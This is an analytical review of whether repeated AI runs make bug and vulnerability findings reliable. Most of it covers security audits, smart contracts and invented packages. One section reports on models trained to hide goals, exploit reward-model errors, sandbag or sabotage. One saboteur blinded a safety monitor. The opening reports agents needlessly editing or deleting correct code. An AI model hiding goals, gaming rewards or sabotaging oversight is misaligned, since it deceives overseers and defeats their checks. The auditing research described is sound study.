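A fix doesn't prove that a finding was true either. Developers may make a harmless change because that is quicker than disputing the finding, and AI agents may be even more willing to edit correct code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested three Claude models, each working alone, with instructions to review and fix five pull requests that contained no defects. Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64 percent of its 25 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in all of its runs. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80 percent of its runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20 percent. Cursor has been testing Autofix, a feature in which an agent automatically patches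 the bugs that Bugbot reports. If developers accept these patches without checking the original claims, the resolution rate could rise even when the claims are false.

Matching a human review comment is a similarly incomplete test. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 issues that human reviewers had raised in 200 pull requests. Eighty experienced engineers then checked comments from six AI models, which added 1,114 verified issues. A tool that reported exactly these 1,505 issues would have perfect precision, but it would score 26 percent against the human reviewers' list alone. The 17 percent precision in *SWR-Bench* may therefore understate the share of comments that were true, even though the researchers removed pull requests with problems that developers had fixed later.

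Yang and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by using only bugs that people confirmed and fixed. They checked 40 of these bugs by hand and found that 37 were concrete defects a reviewer could have detected from the available context. This makes their measure of recall more trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether an agent's other comments are true.

The same gap limits the most direct evidence for voting on general bugs. In Paina and colleagues' study, requiring all ten runs to agree raised precision, measured against the maintainers' fixes, from 7.0 to 10.5 percent. But the panel judged 84 percent of the findings that didn't match a fix to be real bugs, compared with 96 percent of those that did. If those rates are the same at every level of recurrence, requiring agreement would raise the share of findings that are real only from 84.8 to 85.3 percent. Recurring findings would then be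 noticeably more likely to interest a maintainer but hardly more likely to be true.

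## What does repetition add when agents audit AI models and smart contracts?

An alignment audit searches an AI model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. To test an auditor, researchers train a model to have a particular flaw and not to admit it, then see whether the auditor can name the flaw. Planting the flaw themselves lets them avoid part of the problem of incomplete reference sets.

### Combining many investigations

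In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that attempts this task. Its target was a model from an earlier study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Researchers in that study had taught the model about errors in reward models, which score a model's responses during training, and had trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then did whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, also titled *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, it had 53 such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Three of four human teams had uncovered the hidden goal behind these biases.

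Anthropic's agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It named the hidden goal in 13 percent of its investigations. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42 percent.

Boyer reports that the combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. In its summary, Anthropic says that the agent aggregated findings and doesn't mention a vote, so the agent probably weighed what the reports contained. The success rates rule out a majority vote but not every kind of counting. If each report independently has a 13 percent chance of naming the hidden goal, the chance that at least six of ten do so is below 0.1 percent. The chance that at least two do is 38 percent, close to the 42 percent success rate that Anthropic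 measured. An agent that simply chose the claim that appeared in the most reports could have done about as well, provided that the wrong claims differed from report to report.

If the ten reports were independent, at least one would name the goal 75 percent of the time. In that case, the combining agent often failed to recognise a correct answer in the reports. Some of its successes may also have come from further investigation, since the reports were only its starting point.

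These figures measure how often an audit names a flaw that is known to be there. They don't measure how often several investigations agree on a flaw that the model doesn't have. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same model, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

Boyer notes that in another test the agent investigated models with ten different planted behaviours, 50 times each. It still failed to identify two of the behaviours: writing code that only passes particular tests, and deliberately underperforming on research.

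### The same flaw with different tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide much more data on variation between runs. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent kept a log of its observations and a list of suspected behaviours, which it narrowed at the end to at most ten predictions. A run succeeded if any prediction matched the hidden behaviour.

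With ordinary chat alone, 35.5 percent of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a helper model to write many text fragments, which the target continued outside the usual chat format, where it was less guarded. The table shows how much the recurrence of one true finding depended on the tools. The figures for opposition to AI regulation come from one version of the model, and the other figures combine four versions.

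| Planted behaviour | Tools | Runs that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes AI regulation | Chat only | 1 of 16 |
| | Labelled features of the model's internal activity | 8 of 16 |
| | A second model that describes that activity in words | 14 of 16 |
| | Many text fragments to continue | 15 of 16 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | Chat only | 17 of 64 |
| | Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 41 of 64 |
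| Withholds information to protect animals | Chat only | 60 of 64 |
| | Summaries from Petri | 37 of 64 |

The opposition to AI regulation was equally real in every row. With chat alone, it turned up only once and would have failed any vote, while with the text fragments it would have passed almost any threshold. If the chat-only agent has a 1 in 16 chance of finding it, it would need 43 runs to match the chance of success of one run with the better tool. One success in 16 is a rough basis for that estimate, but an auditor who can do more runs may do better to change the tools than to repeat the same audit.

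Tools can also lead separate runs to the same wrong conclusion. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these runs used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Chat-only runs almost never raised these ideas. Another tool changed the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the target then often confessed to misconduct it had not committed. With that tool, the success rate fell to 22.3 percent. If several runs report the same confession, the tool may have caused it.

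Agents can misinterpret accurate evidence too. One planted behaviour made the model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, and missed the planted behaviour.

*AuditBench* does not measure whether recurring predictions are more often true. A successful run can contain one correct prediction and nine wrong ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not report how often the wrong ones recurred in other runs. Some predictions counted as wrong may be true, because the original Llama model had its own quirks that the researchers did not remove.

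### Repeating the audit or repeating the behaviour

An auditor of AI models can rerun the investigator agent to see how often it makes a claim. To test the claim itself, the auditor can prompt the target model again and see how often it behaves as claimed.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the direct test when they checked their models for behaviour they had not planted. A language model flagged anything suspicious in 11,060 audit transcripts, and the researchers then sampled about 17,000 new responses from the affected models. They could reproduce only one of the flagged behaviours, in which some models continued past the end of their own answer and wrote the user's next message.

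This behaviour appeared in 20.3 percent of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with one method. The researchers traced it to a mistake in that method's training data, where an average of 11.2 percent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. In the worst-affected model, 66.3 percent of test responses contained an invented user message. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the model, a classifier flagged only 0.6 percent, and these were false alarms. The recurrence pointed to a real fault, but finding the cause and fixing it provided much stronger evidence.

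The other flagged behaviours appeared in fewer than 1 percent of new responses, and the researchers suggest that sampling had produced them by chance. But a behaviour may depend on a trigger that the new prompts lack, so a low rate with these prompts doesn't show that it is rare everywhere.

Some behaviours are unacceptable even at a low rate. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two harmless versions. They ran Anthropic's usual automated audit, which produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 different starting instructions, along with a summary report and average scores for each model.

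The report and the averages exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although the transcripts contained clear evidence against all three. In one transcript, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor made its detection functions return empty results. In another, a model wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The automated auditor almost always flagged such transcripts when it judged them individually, but it lost the evidence when it combined them.

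An average score can hide a rare act. Suppose 1 percent of a model's transcripts show sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2. The overall average is then 2.08, only 0.08 higher, and ordinary variation between models can exceed that. The harmless versions in this test also behaved erratically at times, which raised their scores. Comparing averages with the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved less, would have exposed all three sabotaging models.

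A human auditor correctly classified all five models within two hours, without knowing beforehand which were saboteurs. He read the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour, rather than looking for what most transcripts had in common. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model. This worked because a single transcript can prove that a model did something, whereas someone still has to check the code to confirm a single bug report.

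### Voting on smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money. Developers cannot edit its code after they deploy it, so a missed bug can be expensive. In 2016, an attacker took about $60 million from a fund called The DAO through a reentrancy bug, which allows repeated withdrawals before the contract updates its records.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner*, tested whether votes across models find more of these bugs. They trained five small open models on examples of vulnerable contracts, then had each model list the most severe vulnerabilities in 108 other contracts. A vote went to a pair consisting of a function and a type of vulnerability. In the weighted version, the score of pair *j* is

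score(*j*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢⱼ

where *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 if model *i* reported the pair and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is larger for models that had found more of the known bugs. The other version gives every model one vote and settles ties in favour of the model that ranks higher in an order learned from separate examples. Both keep the five pairs with the most support.

Each contract had one known vulnerability. The table shows how often each method put it first or among its top five, in percent.

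| Method | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 27 | 31 |
| CodeGemma | 28 | 38 |
| Nxcode | 34 | 34 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 38 | 56 |
| Weighted vote | 9 | 56 |
| Vote with learned tie-breaking | 40 | 60 |

The weighted vote found no more bugs than DeepSeek-Coder alone, and it ranked the right one first far less often than any single model. The tie-breaking vote beat DeepSeek-Coder by four percentage points, or about four contracts. Yuan and colleagues report a 19 percent improvement over single models, but that matches the gap to OpenCodeInterpreter, not to the best model. Training helped much more than voting, raising DeepSeek-Coder's top-five rate from 14 to 56 percent.

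The result also depends on the matching rule. When the researchers instead compared the wording of each description with the known bug and accepted a loose resemblance, the weighted vote led with 84 percent in the top five, compared with 82 percent for DeepSeek-Coder and 73 percent for the tie-breaking vote. When they required a very close resemblance, the weighted vote scored zero and OpenCodeInterpreter scored 25 percent. Yuan and colleagues suspect that voting sometimes amplifies shallow agreement.

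Agreement did correlate with correctness. Four or five models usually agreed on contracts that both DeepSeek-Coder and the ensemble got right. Agreement was low where both were wrong, but also where DeepSeek-Coder was right and the other models outvoted it. Most of the contracts that all five models got right contained integer overflows, in which a number exceeds the range the program can store. This was also the most common fault in one of the two training sets, so the agreement may mostly reflect the models' shared training.

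Yuan and colleagues report coverage of known bugs, but not whether recurring findings were valid. Every contract they tested was vulnerable, and only finding the known bug counted as a success. If all five models agreed on some other fault, the study would not show whether it was real. The models invented vulnerabilities or contradicted themselves about 10 percent of the time, but the researchers do not say how often the same invented vulnerability recurred.

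### Several models or several runs

Yuan and colleagues took one output from each model at a temperature of 0.1, so their votes show almost nothing about how a single model varies between runs. They propose repeated sampling as future work. More runs of one model only measure its detection probability more precisely, whereas adding a different model shows whether a system with other training makes the same claim. That is better evidence as long as the two models don't share the same errors.

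Different models also need different weights. The earlier Bayesian formula assumed that every run had the same probability *t* of reporting a true finding and *f* of reporting a false one. With several models, each has its own *t* and *f*, and a report from model *i* multiplies the odds that the finding is true by *t*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ. Suppose one model reports 60 percent of true findings and 30 percent of false ones, while another reports 30 percent of true findings and 3 percent of false ones. A report from the first doubles the odds, and a report from the second multiplies them by ten. Weights based on the share of known bugs found, like those in LLMBugScanner, would give the first model twice the influence of the second. Researchers would have to measure false reports as well to correct this.

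There is little evidence from repeated runs of one model on smart contracts. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) covers one of the main benchmarks for agents that audit contracts, but it ran each agent once per task, as the original EVMbench study had, so its results can't be used to measure recurrence between runs. They do show some agreement between different agents. Most configurations caught well-known patterns such as missing access controls and simple reentrancy, while agents consistently missed flaws specific to the design of one financial application. Specific guidance from a human auditor improved their performance.

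*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent findings from repeated analysis as one of the basic problems of using a language model directly, but gives no figures. The paper's own system checks each finding instead of counting votes.

Their cost figures suggest why discarding one-off findings is risky in this field. An audit with a leading model often costs $20 to $50, so ten runs would cost at most about $500, while a manual audit of a medium-sized financial application costs $70,000 or more. Most of the cost of keeping every finding from every run comes from reviewing them. When Hu and colleagues tried three existing AI tools on 80 real applications, the tools either found almost nothing or had false-positive rates above 97 percent. Even so, if a one-off finding has a 1 percent chance of being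 a bug that would cost $1 million, ignoring it has an expected cost of $10,000, which is more than an auditor would usually charge to check one function.

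## Why do some false findings come back in every run?

A false finding can recur as often as a real one. In Snyk's benchmark, Tal and colleagues found one false and one real SQL injection report that each appeared in all 25 Claude scans of its application.

In the first application, a visitor supplies a username, and the program inserts it into the text of a database query. If a database ran that text, an attacker could submit a name containing a quotation mark followed by further commands. But the program passes the text to a helper function called `dbQuery`, which does only two things:

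```
console.log("Query:", sql);
return [];
```

The helper writes the query to a log and returns an empty list. No database receives the query, so the finding is false, and Snyk's scanner was right not to report it. The helper is in the same small project, so the models had access to the code that disproves the finding.

The second application keeps a to-do list, and deletes an item with this command:

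```
db.prepare("DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = " + id).all()
```

This time the text does go to a database. An `id` of `1 OR 1=1` would delete every item on the list, unless other code restricts the value to a number. Snyk's scanner did not report this line, and Tal and colleagues think the models probably found a real gap in the scanner.

Both reports appeared in 25 out of 25 runs, so recurrence gives no reason to believe one over the other. A reviewer can tell them apart by following the query text one step further, to the function that receives it. For three of the five Claude configurations, these two were the only SQL injection reports outside the reference set. Tal and colleagues counted each configuration separately, so if the models cited the same lines each time, the two reports account for ten of the 22 unmatched findings that appeared in all five runs.

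### A flaw before and after its repair

A more direct test gives a model the same code with and without the flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One function copied up to 400 bytes of a network client's credentials into a 128-byte buffer without checking their length, which could let an attacker take over the machine. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, from the security company AISLE, reported that eight smaller models found the flaw when given the function. A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of those models the repaired function, and the model still reported a vulnerability.

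Fort called this a fair test and ran both versions through six models, three times each.

| Model | Reported a flaw in the vulnerable code | Reported a flaw in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Five of the six models reported a flaw in the repaired code at least once, and three did so every time. Overall, 12 of the 18 runs on safe code gave a false alarm.

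Across the six models, a single report therefore multiplies the odds that the flaw is present by 1.5 (18/18 divided by 12/18). If the runs were independent, three reports would multiply the odds by about 3.4. But half of the models raised the false alarm in all three runs, so three reports out of three only double the odds. For GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, three reports leave the odds unchanged, so their agreement across runs was no evidence of the flaw in this function. These figures are rough because they come from one function and three trials per model.

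Critics argued that finding the flaw means little if a model also reports it in safe code. Specificity, the share of safe cases that a test does not flag, was 6 out of 18 here, or 33 percent. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) added that AISLE's prompts had practically described the flaw. When Semgrep gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, none described it completely and correctly in any of eight attempts.

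Fort agreed that most of the models had poor specificity on this task and that the prompts had probably encouraged them to report something. He said this is why a model needs a larger system around it to filter out its errors. He had also said from the start that the tests measured whether a model can recognise a flaw once something else has narrowed the search. That defence is reasonable, but the filtering then has to come from something other than repeating the same prompt.

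### Code that resembles a known fault

Snyk's logging helper and the repaired FreeBSD function both closely resemble vulnerable code. Joining user input to an SQL query is the textbook sign of SQL injection, and the repaired function differs from the vulnerable one only by an added length check. The resemblance is part of the input, so it is present in every run.

Another example in Fort's post is a short Java program from a public set of security exercises. The program makes a list containing the word "safe", the user's input and the word "moresafe", in that order. It removes the first entry, then puts the entry at position 1 into an SQL query. Java counts positions from zero, so position 1 now holds "moresafe", and the user's input never reaches the query. Fort tried 11 models on this program three or four times each. Six were wrong every time, three were right every time, and only two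 changed their answers, so repeated attempts rarely corrected a model that had misjudged the program. Many of these models are now old, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 passed.

When a finding is false, the model has usually read the code correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how AI auditors respond to evidence from other tools, found that its models made almost no errors about a program's local structure but went wrong when judging what that structure implied. Similarly, the largest group of false positives in *SWR-Bench* came from applying a programming rule without understanding the surrounding code. A second run may therefore read the code correctly again and draw the same wrong conclusion.

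*Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code and examined their explanations as well as their verdicts. Fewer than 30 percent of the responses reasoned correctly about both versions. Even when a model identified a vulnerability, it typically could not explain why the repair worked. A model that doesn't understand why a repair works has little basis for recognizing that the vulnerability is gone.

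Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, classified the causes of 5,896 false positives from 24 open-source projects and modules. In 3,734 cases, or 63 percent, the tool had misidentified the role of some point in the program. Treating a logging function as a database call would be one such mistake. The total includes false positives from both traditional scanners and AI tools. An AI agent assigned most of the labels, and people checked samples. The researchers didn't measure recurrence, although the traditional scanners' errors would return in every scan.

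### Context that every run lacks

In the FreeBSD test, the most common argument for the false finding was that the credential length could be negative. A negative length would be below the limit, so it would pass the new length check and could then cause an overflow. The argument fails because FreeBSD declares the length as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative.

That declaration is in another file, and the models had received only the function and some notes about its role, so running the prompt again could not supply it. Even without the declaration, the models that made this argument could have rejected it, but they overlooked a rule of C. The check compares the length with a value that C treats as unsigned, so C would convert −1 to about 4.3 billion before comparing them, and the check would reject it.

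Li and colleagues attribute another 861 of their false positives, about 15 percent, to missing context from other functions. For example, a tool may report that a function uses a value without checking it because the code excerpt it received leaves out the calling function, which has already checked the value. If every run receives the same excerpt, every run will lack that context.

An agent that chooses its own files is different, because one run may open the file containing the declaration while another does not. The false finding recurs only in runs that don't open that file. A single run that rejects the finding and cites the declaration is therefore better evidence than several runs that report the finding without opening the file.

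### Errors that come from the model

Other false claims come from what the model learned, even when nothing in the input is misleading. For example, models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that nobody has published. An attacker can then publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it. Invented packages are useful for studying this kind of false claim because researchers can look up whether a package exists.

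In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) repeated 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package, running each one ten times. The same invented name came back in all ten attempts for 43 percent of the prompts, in none for 39 percent, and in some for about 18 percent. Most of the false claims thus resembled either the systematic or the passing errors in the earlier worked example.

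An invented name had to appear once to enter this sample, so the sample contains a larger share of persistent errors than a list of every name the models could invent. A reviewer with a report in hand is in the same position, because that report has also appeared once. Ten more runs would expose many of the passing errors but leave the persistent ones looking well supported. Spracklen and colleagues did not measure how often the names of real packages came back, so the study doesn't give a likelihood ratio. They also used models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama.

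In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with trivia and science questions. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it when always choosing the most likely token and gives an answer with the same meaning in all 15 random samples. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeating a question could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

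Semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement described earlier, was almost useless against these errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, it rated a varying error as less certain than a correct answer 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, the rate was only 36% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The rate can fall below 50% because self-consistent errors show almost no disagreement, while some correct answers vary between samples. In those cases, a reviewer who ranked answers by agreement would trust these errors more than many correct answers.

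Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors come from common misconceptions in the training data, or from biases that models acquire when companies train them on example answers, but they did not establish the cause. Their tests used short factual questions, and nobody has shown that the trend with model size holds for bug reports.

### Do different models make the same mistake?

If false findings came only from one model's quirks, a different model would rarely repeat them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

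| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Choosing models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

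Shared training data could explain this agreement, but so could the questions themselves. The figures for random choice hold only if every wrong option is equally tempting, but on many questions one is much more tempting than the rest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* suggests that an attractive wrong option often explains the shared mistakes in its tests. Misleading code could likewise lead models trained on entirely different data to make the same mistake.

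A second model can expose most of the first one's persistent errors and still tend to agree with it when both are wrong. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a self-consistent error. Their percentage is a share of all those questions, including ones Llama answered correctly, whereas Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. For example, if Llama were wrong on one in six of the questions in Tan's comparison and repeated Qwen's mistake on 60 percent of those, the overlap would be 10 percent.

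Counting distinct names can understate how often models invent the same software packages. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models they tested. That figure counts a name invented once the same as one invented hundreds of times, and a name that appears only once can't be shared. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models had 104 invented names in common, which made up less than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct inventions but 42 percent of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363).

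Models can therefore share only a few distinct errors but make them often. Churilov suggests two reasons for the shared names. The first is that tutorials and documentation often call a package by an informal name, and models from different companies learn from similar public text. The second is that models extend naming conventions too far. For instance, the web framework Ember has components with names such as `@ember/service`, which look like separate packages but are available only as part of the main one. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the study does not update the 43 percent figure for names that came back in all ten attempts.

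Models that agreed were sometimes right when the reference set was wrong. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted 26 more Python names as invented by all five models. The names were correct, because a package's name in Python code can differ from the name used to install it. As with Snyk's second SQL injection report, the researcher had to check the claim itself to discover this.

### What a second model or a changed prompt can correct

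A second model helps when it does not make the same mistake as the first. In the FreeBSD test, GPT-OSS-120b would have corrected GPT-OSS-20b every time, although OpenAI made both. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, which come from other companies, would have confirmed GPT-OSS-20b's false report every time. The five models other than GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw in the repaired code in 9 of their 15 runs, so a randomly chosen second opinion would have supported the error 60 percent of the time.

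Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's ability to detect another model's errors can depend more on how capable it is than on whether it has a different maker. They trained a small classifier to detect wrong answers from a model's internal activity while it processes the answer. On Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a classifier using that model's own activity had a 0.83 probability of ranking a wrong answer below a right one. This rose to 0.87 with activity from either a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three-billion-parameter models from either family scored 0.81, although combining them with the original model gave a small improvement.

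A second model can also find what the first consistently misses. When Semgrep scanned whole files, Claude Opus 4.6 named the vulnerable FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs and Qwen 3.6 Plus in one. On an OpenBSD file, Qwen named the right function in all eight runs and Opus in none. In most of these cases, though, the model first reported a different bug, so a reviewer would still have had to work out which report to believe.

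When two models share an error, the second model's agreement makes the false finding look better supported. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. All 25 scans in each of Snyk's two cases used Claude models, so the scans cannot show whether another company's model would have recognised that `dbQuery` only writes to a log.

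Changing the prompt can help if the new question is about the fact that matters. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models directly whether a named package was valid, and three answered correctly more than 75 percent of the time about names they had produced themselves. The models could therefore detect many errors that they would have repeated if given the original task again. For Snyk's first case, a similar question would be what `dbQuery` does with the text it receives.

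Asking a model to check its own answers helped less than giving it new information. Spracklen and colleagues let two models review their package names and try again up to five times. This reduced the share of invented packages by 19 percent for DeepSeek Coder but only 3 percent for CodeLlama. Self-checking depended on how well the model could already recognise its mistakes, and CodeLlama tended to call almost every package valid. Adding information about relevant real packages to the prompt reduced the share by 24 percent for DeepSeek Coder and 49 percent for CodeLlama.

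AISLE's follow-up, Fort's *System Over Model*, tested a scanner that reviews each finding sceptically over five rounds and can search the rest of the code, where it could find a declaration like the one the earlier prompts left out. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired function in all three earlier runs, but it did so in none of the runs with this scanner. The sceptical review may also have made models miss the real flaw, which GPT-OSS-20b now found in only two of three runs and Qwen3 32B in only one. However, the models also had to search a whole file of 1,653 lines this time, which could instead explain the misses. Fort did not retest Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 or Codestral, which had produced eight of the 12 false alarms.

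Agents may endorse a false finding even when told to disprove it. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) had AI agents look for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had other agents attack each claim. More than 80 agents, including ten dedicated reviewers, endorsed a claim that an attacker could decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to altered ones. A fresh agent then compiled OpenSSL, tested the claim, and found it was false. Agarwal went on to require such a test for every finding. Across the project, a critic from a different model family rejected about five false findings that earlier reviewers had passed. These were only about 3 percent of all rejections, but the critic saw only the claims that had survived the earlier stages.

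## When was a rare finding the one that mattered?

Some real and serious findings appear in very few runs, while some false ones return in every run. Published accounts tend to focus on the run that succeeded, but to judge whether a finding was rare, a reader also needs to know how many attempts failed and how many false reports came with it.

### One flaw in a hundred runs

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan described an early case in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and wanted to see whether OpenAI's o3, now long overtaken by newer models, could find it too. The flaw was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Such errors can let an attacker take control.

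Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and asked it to look for errors of this type. In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw 8 times, reported no bug 66 times, and made 28 false reports. (The figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs made more than one report.) A majority vote would therefore have declared the code safe.

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all the commands the server handles, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. This time o3 found the known flaw only once. But among the other outputs, he noticed a report of a similar flaw that he had not known about, now listed as CVE-2025-37899. Two connections to the server can share one session. When one of them logs off, the server frees the user's record, even if a request still in progress on the other connection needs it. According to o3's report, an attacker could use this to run code inside the kernel.

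Heelan doesn't say how many of the 100 runs reported the new flaw, so more than one may have found it. The table shows how often a finding would appear in 100 independent runs, depending on the chance that any one run detects it.

| Detection probability | Never appears | Appears once | Appears at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2% | 13% | 27% | 60% |
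| 5% | 0.6% | 3% | 96% |
| 8% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

A flaw with a 1 percent chance of being detected in each run would fail a two-vote threshold 74 percent of the time over 100 runs. It would need about 470 runs to have a 95 percent chance of passing. Such a low detection probability may reflect the set-up more than the flaw. The known flaw would almost certainly have passed the same threshold in the first experiment, where o3 found it in 8 runs, but it failed in the second, where o3 had more code to read.

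In the second experiment, Heelan put the ratio of useful to useless reports at about 1 to 50. He doesn't say how often any particular false claim recurred, but one with a 5 percent chance of appearing in each run would pass a two-vote threshold far more often than the known flaw. In a comment under the post, he argued that it doesn't matter if 99 percent of the output is nonsense, as long as there is some way to verify the reports.

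Reports of the same flaw can also differ in value. Heelan had proposed fixing the first flaw by clearing the program's reference to the freed memory. He realised from o3's report on the new flaw that another connection could still use the memory just before the program cleared the reference. When he reread o3's earlier reports, he found that some contained the same mistake, while others correctly described his fix as insufficient. A tool that merged these reports and kept only one description could have lost the better diagnosis.

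### A thousand attempts on OpenBSD

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much larger search, which used Anthropic's model to look for vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand attempts cost less than $20,000 in total. The most critical result was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The attempt that found this flaw cost less than $50. The search also produced several dozen other findings.

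The flaw is in the OpenBSD code that tracks missing data. When part of a transmission goes missing, the receiver can report to the sender which later parts arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code did not check whether the start of a reported range was plausible. An attacker could choose a start about two billion bytes from the real data. This made the arithmetic overflow, so the code treated the start as both before the gap and after the last byte received. The code then deleted the only gap on the list and tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, which crashed the machine.

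Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file, starting with the ones the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. The thousand attempts were therefore not repeated runs in the usual sense, and one success among them doesn't mean the detection probability was 0.1 percent. Most of the agents were focused on other files, so the flaw could have been found only once even if any agent assigned to the right file would have spotted it. Carlini and colleagues also don't say whether another attempt found it.

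Later tests suggest that some models can easily find the flaw once they are looking at the right code. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a workflow in which a model divides a file into sections and a separate agent examines each one. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 found it in none. Three runs are few, but a model that finds the flaw less than 37 percent of the time would succeed in all three at most about 5 percent of the time. Vidoc has an interest in the result because it sells AI security tools and argues that public models can already do much of this work.

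By contrast, when Semgrep tested Opus 4.6 on whole files, it never named the vulnerable function in an OpenBSD file in eight attempts. Dividing the file into sections may explain some of the difference. Smaller models also disagreed about the flaw in AISLE's tests. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole attack in a single run, while Qwen3 32B judged the code robust.

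Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which attempt would succeed. A team that wanted every finding to appear twice would have needed to cover each file at least twice, raising the total cost to as much as $40,000. Anthropic's agents instead tested their suspicions by running the software, and submitted a proof of concept with each bug they reported.

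### Five scans of security firmware

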